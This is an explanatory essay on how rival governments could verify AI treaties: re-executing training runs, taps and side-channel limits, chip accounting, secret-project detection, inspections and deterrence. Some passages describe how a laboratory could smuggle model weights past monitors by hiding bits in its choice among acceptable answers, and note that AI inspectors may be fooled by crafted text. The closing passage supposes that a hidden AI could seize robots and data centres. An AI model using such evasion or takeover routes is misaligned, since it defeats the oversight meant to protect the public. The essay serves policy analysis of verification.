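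A successful re-run shows that the declared code and data can produce the declared result. It does not quite prove that the laboratory did the work, because a dishonest laboratory might try to construct a record that would pass. To make this harder, researchers have proposed requiring the laboratory to start from random weights and take the training data in a random order, with neither under its control. The verifier could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data, as a genuine one should. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments and that somebody may find a new way around them.

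The verifier would learn a lot about the laboratory's progress from re-execution, since it confirms how much compute went into a model, and could also use the sealed computers to test what the model can do. Re-execution is less useful for discovering the laboratory's aims. Cankaya considers secretly using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. He suggests that an AI inspector in the sealed room could read the sampled questions and answers and judge whether they break a rule. Researchers have not established how well such inspectors resist text written to fool them, and even a reliable inspector could not always distinguish a vaccine maker's question from a weapons designer's.

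### Why honest runs may not match

Re-execution is harder because AI chips can get different answers to the same problem. They round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round this to 1,000. Adding another 4 would leave it at 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get a total of 1,008, which it would round to 1,010.

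AI chips keep more digits than this, but they split very long sums among many small processing units. The order of addition may depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip is handling together. When two words are almost equally likely to come next in an answer, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

A verifier who treated every mismatch as fraud would accuse honest laboratories. If one honest record in 1,000 fails to match, an audit of 300 records would find at least one mismatch 26% of the time at an honest laboratory and about 96% of the time at a laboratory that had falsified 1% of its records. That result is only about 3.7 times as likely at the cheating laboratory. A verifier who initially saw a 10% chance of cheating should therefore raise that estimate to about 29% after such a result.

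That would justify looking further but not abandoning the treaty. Checking another 3,000 records would usually show whether the laboratory was honest, because an honest one would produce about 3 mismatches and a dishonest one about 33. Cankaya, who cites the American mistakes over Iraq as a warning, wants both sides to agree in advance how they would investigate a mismatch. The laboratory would disclose more at each stage until the verifier could tell a technical fault from deception.

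It may be possible to remove the differences altogether. Cankaya argues that trusted computers can reproduce a result exactly if the laboratory records details such as the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. He has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using software that imitates the original chips' rounding but is not yet efficient. DeepSeek has also helped, perhaps unintentionally, with software it published alongside its V4 model in April 2026. According to Cankaya and colleagues, this software gives identical results however the requests are batched, supposedly with little loss of speed.

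### Limiting what can leave the building

The taps are of little use if the laboratory can send data around them, for example by radio or through the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and ways to block them. It concludes that preventing every leak would be much more expensive than limiting leaks to a few kilobits a second, and that the lower standard would usually be enough.

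The reason is the size of AI models. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits. At 5 kilobits a second, copying it out of the building would take

5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 5,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds

or about three and a half years. If the laboratory secretly trained a model on the monitored chips, it would have great difficulty moving the model anywhere else. A link this slow is also useless for the usual method of training one model across several sites.

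However, the laboratory could use a secret model without taking it out of the building. At 5 kilobits a second, the laboratory could send out 54 megabytes a day, enough for dozens of long books in plain text. That could include weapon designs or military plans produced by the model. Although the limit makes a model hard to remove, it does little to prevent the laboratory from using one, so the verifier still needs to account for the chips' time.

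The ordinary cable may be a bigger problem than the hidden routes. If the verifier has to accept small numerical differences between runs, the laboratory can hide information in its choice among acceptable answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

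At this speed, the 70-billion-parameter model would have left the data centre in less than four hours. This is a worst case, since it assumes that every chip is fully busy answering users and that the laboratory controls every answer. But that speed is 8,000 times the 5-kilobit limit, which makes exact re-execution much more urgent than better shielding.

### What existed by mid-2026

Nobody had yet combined these parts into a working system. Cankaya and colleagues had tested their design for a tap only in a software simulation, according to their paper, which Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published in April. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The team had reason to think hardware could keep up, because other researchers had already built a device that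 removes hidden signals from network traffic at that speed. Taps are ordinary equipment. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic.

They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. MIRI estimates that the shielding, filters and sensors to limit leaks would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or between 0.1% and 0.5% of the cost of the hardware at $4 million a rack. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

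The MIRI estimate comes from a three-week study without a prototype. The most uncertain item is the filters for the power cables, because manufacturers make them mostly by hand and in small numbers. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart to search for hidden devices might destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Cankaya led the Oxford paper and wrote both MIRI documents, so one mistaken assumption could affect all the estimates.

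In a 2025 paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues thought that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They mention 2024 grants of $4.1 million, about the price of one of MIRI's racks, for research on a closely related kind of device, and another $2–10 million that a funder expected to give in 2025. They recommend building prototypes and inviting the best available hackers to attack them before starting mass production. Cankaya's design goal is a system that governments could install within weeks or months of a decision. Governments that signed a treaty in 2026 would have had to rely at first on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, since these need little new technology.

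### Objections to monitoring

The laboratory has reason to fear theft, because the sealed room would contain its most valuable secrets alongside computers supplied by its rival. Cankaya's design keeps the room inside the laboratory's own building and disconnects it from outside networks. The laboratory receives a copy of every message that leaves the room and can delay or regroup messages so that their timing carries no hidden signal. He admits that even a few leaked bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the two sides would have to agree how many faults to tolerate.

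Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Engineers built machines that measured the radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether it had passed. This is encouraging, but those machines performed one simple test. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers tried for about thirty years and never produced an electronic system that both sides could trust for anything much more complicated.

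Zero-knowledge proofs, which let the laboratory show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace the sealed room. They are still slow. Researchers needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model, which the chip could ordinarily run in less than a second. Checking only a random sample of answers makes the delay more tolerable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of a 200,000-chip site's answers were false. The largest models would require many more chips, and the proofs don't yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

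Another objection is that each side may distrust the other's chips and those of any foreign supplier. Cankaya proposes putting three sets of computers in the sealed room, one trusted by the laboratory, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three check the same records, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree. The heavy calculations could run on AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer would give these chips the inputs but withhold the result the laboratory claimed, so a sabotaged chip could not just copy it.

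This seems a better approach than trying to build a chip that both rivals would trust. But it works only if the three sets don't share a weakness, which may be difficult to arrange when so few companies make advanced processors. Also, if the computers gave different results, the verifier couldn't reach a verdict, and each government would probably blame the other's equipment.

Finally, monitoring could give too much power to whoever controls it. In one version of the on-chip system, chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a new licence. A government that issued the licences could cripple a rival's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Alternatively, the laboratory could issue its own licences, and the verifier could observe every licence but not refuse one. Taps and meters are safer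 in this respect because they don't need a way to switch chips off.

They would also limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That limit may be hard to keep, because as chips and training methods improve, a dangerous model will need less compute and governments will be tempted to monitor smaller and smaller projects. Baker and colleagues think this approach probably can't prevent violations indefinitely. They would instead monitor the most advanced models, so that governments could prepare defences against new abilities before those abilities spread to everyone else.

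## The search for an undeclared AI project

Taps and meters in a declared data centre cannot detect a second one that the host has kept secret. To find it, a rival government would have to search a country whose leaders may be trying to mislead that government. No treaty gives any government the right to search another country for secret AI projects. The United States and China, which own most of the relevant hardware, have so far agreed only to hold talks.

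### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced them as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September negotiators discussed AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

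InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not specify which incidents would call for a warning, what each side would tell the other or when the channel would open. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

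A channel of this kind relies on governments to report on themselves. If a secret project caused an accident abroad, its government could use the channel to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the warning might reveal the project. Soviet officials faced a similar choice after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and blamed contaminated meat.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more coordination against AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for that month took place.

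The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written version would be hard to check, because a program that advises a general can run on the same computers as one that replaces him. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

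### A joint paper on verification

Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western specialists. It draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could check about each other's AI. The paper begins by turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, a promise to train no model with more than a certain amount of compute is specific enough to test, unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly.

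They describe three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and think the three would work best together. Examples would be, respectively, an outside evaluator in a laboratory, a zero-knowledge proof and a network tap. They also want the two countries to develop verification tools through research that both trust, which would help ease each side's suspicion of the other's equipment.

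The paper says that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry. It is meant to support discussion and does not offer a draft treaty. Still, it is useful that Chinese and Western specialists could agree on a list of methods, since Beijing could easily dismiss a purely American proposal as a plan for spying.

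Checkable claims are most useful for work that a state admits to. A state's only claim about a hidden project is that it does not exist, and an outsider needs a way to search the whole country to test that claim.

### Following the chips

A search could start at the factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the compute used for training. It would enforce the cap partly by tracking AI chips. Investigators would take the manufacturers' production records, use sales records to find the customers, and then visit the customers to count the chips. The calculation resembles the one that nuclear inspectors make for uranium:

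chips made − chips scrapped − chips located = chips unaccounted for

Analysts often prefer this method to searching for buildings because it can put an upper limit on what a state has hidden. If the production records are complete and only a million chips are missing, no secret project can have more than a million. Searching for buildings gives only a lower limit, since finding fifty data centres shows only that at least fifty exist. Epoch AI estimated that its database, after more than a year of work, covered 46% of the world's AI compute, although most of the owners were not trying to hide.

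An undeclared project would also need a source of chips. Only a few companies can make advanced ones, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Like a hidden data centre, a hidden chip factory would need a building, power and cooling, but it would also need hundreds of specialised machines and a steady supply of parts for them.

However, the upper limit may be too high to be much use. Suppose factories have made the equivalent of 200 million H100s and inspectors have located 197 million. The missing 3 million might be in a secret data centre. But if owners have thrown away 1% of all chips without recording it, 2 million of the missing ones are in rubbish dumps. Unless owners had to keep dead chips and show them to somebody, inspectors could assume that missing chips were hidden, as many outsiders did with Iraq's missing weapons.

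Sales records also become unreliable once resellers are involved. American exporters must already trace their customers down the supply chain, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement still has gaps among resellers and distributors. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, collected press reports of smuggling into China. One smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Sellers said they used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. One Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

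The first of those orders works out to $50,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server cost. At that price, 500,000 chips would cost $25 billion and require more than 200 such orders. A government that wanted that many would probably find it easier to divert chips it had bought legally or made at home, ideally before a treaty required anyone to count them.

A company can rent chips in another country over the internet, so knowing where a chip is does not always reveal who is using it. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treaty inspectors would need rental records as well as a chip count.

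### Power, pictures and money

A large hidden project would still need a lot of electricity. At the efficiency of the first cluster at Musk's Colossus 2, the equivalent of 500,000 H100s would need about 430 megawatts. If the chips were all in one place, they would require the kind of substation and cooling equipment that Epoch AI's analysts look for. A government could disguise the power use by building beside an aluminium smelter, which may use even more power, but analysts could still look for rows of cooling fans on the data centre's roof.

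If the same chips were spread over 100 sites, each site would need only about 4.3 megawatts, not much more than the cluster DeepSeek described in its papers on V3. Training one model across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. But in early 2025, *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) reported a Google DeepMind method that needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Clark concluded that such research further reduces the need for single vast data centres. The research also weakens the argument that a secret Chinese project would have to be on one big campus. Dispersal makes a project harder to see from above, but each site needs its own guards, technicians and network links, so more people could talk about it.

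Financial records are most useful against smugglers, who have to pay foreign suppliers through banks that other governments can question. They would reveal less about a state that bought chips from its own factories with money from a secret defence budget, like the one that funded America's wartime atomic plants. Purchases by less secretive buyers can sometimes reveal what the equipment is for, as well as how much was bought. C4ADS found that Minzu University of China, which serves ethnic minorities, had awarded a contract for a facial recognition server, though a director who was hiding a project would not publish such a contract.

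### The estimate in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed public estimate of how much a state could hide from a determined search comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. *Plan A* recommends a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, until 2040. Both countries would move their chips to data centres that the other could inspect.

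Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says that most of the chips are in data centres too big to hide. Investigators would find most of the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. The forecasters estimate that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

The remaining 1.5% is larger than the secret project in the scenario. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million, but the hidden project has only about 500,000, or 0.25%. A supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces its side competently. Under these assumptions, the forecasters are 80% confident that China could take between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's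 AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. That would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One version of the supplement had a median of 1.5 million, or 0.75%, before allowing for the chance that somebody would discover the project.

The 98.5% figure therefore looks like a cautious minimum for what investigators would find, since the missing 1.5% is just above the top of the forecasters' range. Astral Codex Ten also describes the 1.5% as a share of China's own compute. If the forecasters meant that, a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would imply that China had 33 million, about a sixth of the world's total, which is plausible. If they meant 1.5% of the world's chips, that amount would be six times as large as the project in the scenario.

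Even the smaller project would be enormous by today's standards. In principle, 500,000 H100-equivalents could supply all the chip-hours of DeepSeek V3's official training in less than six hours. In the scenario, though, the declared laboratories use about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the hidden project has. Because compute drives much of the progress in AI, the forecasters expect the hidden project to fall far behind. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that it would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive military advantage.

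### How better algorithms change the estimate

A decade is reassuring only if the hidden project's methods improve slowly. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A 200-fold disadvantage is about 7.6 halvings. If progress continued at that rate and every new idea reached the secret researchers, after

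7.6 × 8 months ≈ 61 months

or about five years, they could do with 500,000 chips what the declared laboratories could do with 100 million at the start. The laboratories would have moved on by then, unless the deal had stopped them. A state that cared about reaching a particular dangerous ability might not mind being behind.

Plan A therefore tries to slow research on algorithms and lets AI improve mainly by adding chips at inspected sites, because spies can copy ideas but not hardware. The scenario also requires laboratories to publish their new methods, partly to give them less reason to invest in finding them. This requirement seems to conflict with keeping good ideas from a secret project. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario reports that one of the forecasters has since said most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because transparency could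 not slow research enough.

Another commenter doubts that regulation could do it either. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that quietly makes its model smarter. By the time the American regulator, busy with dozens of other complaints, has asked India about the paper, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. He does not think governments could slow algorithms by more than a factor of two. By the simple calculation above, halving the speed would turn five years into ten, still close to the forecasters' figure. The larger worry is a sudden breakthrough, which a steady rate of improvement doesn't capture. One critic thinks researchers will probably find a far more efficient way for AI to learn, and wants governments to forbid them to share such work. Under this proposal, Chinese and American officials would sit in each other's laboratories.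 A third participant replied that this would teach both governments the dangerous method, which each could then run in secret.

Better algorithms also make the search harder. At RAND's rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in four years, fewer than the 2,048 in DeepSeek's cluster. An audit that missed one chip in a thousand would be good enough at first but nearly worthless after four years. Astral Codex Ten accepts this and expects such deals to become impossible once researchers can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's equipment.

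Chip failures would partly offset this. One commenter understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If a fifth failed each year, a project that began with 500,000 chips and could not replace them would have about 54,000 left after ten years. Its director could run the chips more gently or keep spares, but this would also slow the work.

The forecasters had different intuitions about secret projects while writing, and they list the subject among those that most need more research. They think somebody would very likely discover a project of this size, but they are more confident that it would progress slowly. They expect that by 2040 inspectors will have reliable lie detectors and better ways of checking AI work without exposing secrets, neither of which exists yet.

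Some of their readers would prefer to reduce the supply of chips. One proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines needed to rebuild those factories. He reasoned that governments could watch for new factories much more easily than for new ideas, and estimated an over 70% chance that espionage would uncover a secret project. A forecaster replied that a hidden project of 100,000 chips would give little advantage in a world full of chips but might give a large one in a world that had destroyed nearly all of them. Both points seem right, since destroying the supply would make cheating harder but more valuable if it succeeded.

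### How long could the staff keep quiet?

A secret project also needs people, and any of them might talk. Suppose each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of exposing the project in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody exposes it in *t* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*Nt*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*pNt*</sup> when *p* is small. The chance of exposure is therefore about

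1 − *e*<sup>−*pNt*</sup>

For 500 people over two years, with *p* at 0.0005, or one in 2,000, this gives 1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39%.

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a much lower value of *p* from conspiracies that eventually came to light, including the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. His figure, chosen to favour the conspirators, was about 4 in a million. With that value, the same 500 people would have only a 0.4% chance of exposure in two years.

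Biopreparat offers a test, since it had some 40,000 employees and lasted about sixteen years before Pasechnik defected. If each employee had a one in 2,000 chance of exposing it each year, outsiders would have heard about it after 18 days on average. Grimes's figure gives an average of about six years and an 8% chance that the programme would stay secret for sixteen. That fits much better, though Biopreparat still stayed secret for longer than the average.

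But most of those employees were not supposed to know they were working on weapons. If clearances were as rare everywhere as at Koltsovo, where 30 of 4,200 staff had one, about 290 people in Biopreparat officially knew. For a group of that size, the value of one in 2,000 gives an average wait of seven years and a 10% chance of lasting sixteen, almost the same result as Grimes's figure gives for the whole staff. The two values need not conflict, because Grimes's may suit a count of everyone on the payroll and the higher one a count of people who know the secret.

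One defection is too little evidence to establish either value. Many of the uncleared staff had probably guessed the purpose, and Western intelligence had other worrying reports before Pasechnik arrived. Soviet citizens also couldn't easily travel. AI engineers can usually travel more freely, and rich employers abroad want to hire them, but their government could take away their passports.

If the higher value is roughly right for people who know the secret, an AI project with 500 of them would have a 92% chance of exposure over ten years. The slow hidden project that the forecasters describe would therefore give rivals many chances to learn of it. However, the director could let AI systems do most of the research. If only 50 people knew the secret, the chance of exposure over ten years would fall to 22%.

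### Asylum, interviews and false witnesses

Governments could try to raise *p*. MIRI's draft treaty provides for interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, with asylum for those who have to flee. If such an offer doubled *p* to one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 500 people would expose a project within two years would rise from 39% to 63%.

The offer would also attract people with invented stories, as Curveball's reports on Iraq showed. Suppose that without asylum there is a 10% chance of a false accusation in those two years, whether or not the project exists. Hearing at least one accusation is then about 4.5 times as likely if the project exists as if it does not. If asylum doubles *p* but triples the chance of a false accusation, the ratio falls to about 2.5. More real witnesses would come forward, but each accusation would be weaker evidence until somebody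 checked it. A good scheme would therefore offer protection first and reward people only for details that others could confirm, such as an address, a delivery date or chip serial numbers.

Interviews inside the suspected country depend less on somebody deciding to speak. Inspectors might ask a chip engineer what he worked on last year and compare his answer with his colleagues'. They could also look for well-known researchers who had stopped publishing and left their usual jobs, as Rudolf Peierls did with German physics lecturers. But an engineer whose family lives under the suspected government has a strong reason to repeat the official account. Inspectors would learn more if they could interview him abroad, accompanied by his family, but a government hiding something would be reluctant to allow that.

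### Inspections at short notice

Once a suspect building has been identified from a witness report or satellite image, inspectors have to enter it. MIRI's draft includes challenge inspections for this purpose, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already has. Any member of the convention may request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state must admit the inspectors, though it may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years. An accuser that finds nothing looks foolish, may have revealed how its spies work, and can expect the accused to demand an inspection in return, as Russia did over biological weapons.

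The host would have some time to prepare a building before inspectors arrived to look for AI chips. It could truck away racks of chips in a day or two, just as Iraq trucked its uranium separators out of Falluja, but it couldn't so easily remove the substation, the cooling pipes and the heavy floor. An empty hall with 5 megawatts of cooling would be good evidence that it had recently held equipment that gave off a lot of heat, and would justify asking where that equipment had gone. Inspectors would be less likely to learn what the chips had been training, because the staff could erase the weights and logs in minutes.

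States also need a reason to accept visits like these. Wasil and colleagues note that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help their members use nuclear technology and chemistry for peaceful purposes. Members of an AI agreement might similarly get access to safe applications. This would probably appeal more to smaller countries than to the United States or China, which can build their own.

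### Deterrence that depends on detection

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under their proposal, no state would try to gain a decisive lead in AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that seemed about to succeed, by hacking it or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres.

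The threat of attack is more likely to deter projects that everyone can see. It does little to deter a director who thinks his project is hidden. It also gives directors a reason to hide their projects, by spreading the work over small sites or moving it underground. Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor may have led Iraq to hide its nuclear work.

A government that wants to attack an undeclared project also has to know where it is. It could conclude from a count of chips that its rival had hidden half a million of them and still not know where any of them were. It would have to attack in time, too, and if it can see construction but not research, it may not know whether the project is months or years from success. Attacking early risks a war over a project that might have failed, but if the government waits, somebody may copy the weights to another site before it attacks.

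False alarms are a greater danger here than in a system of inspections. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a hidden project. Intelligence agencies would detect a real one 70% of the time, the lower end of that commenter's guess about espionage, and would wrongly report one that did not exist 5% of the time. If they report a project, the probability that it exists is

(0.05 × 0.7) ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 42%

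A government that attacked every time it received such a report would be wrong more often than right. Under a treaty, it could instead use the report to request an inspection, and a mistake would cause it some embarrassment.

The commenter who proposed destroying the chip supply also relied on the threat of bombing, but he thought cheats would be easier to catch under his proposal. To gain military power, a secret AI would need to build robots, weapons and more chips, and somebody would notice because so few would exist. He argued that Plan A is more vulnerable because a hidden AI could try to take over the robots and data centres that the plan had allowed everyone to build. If he is right, outsiders might get a last warning from what a secret project did after it succeeded, but they would still have to act before the project was too strong to stop.
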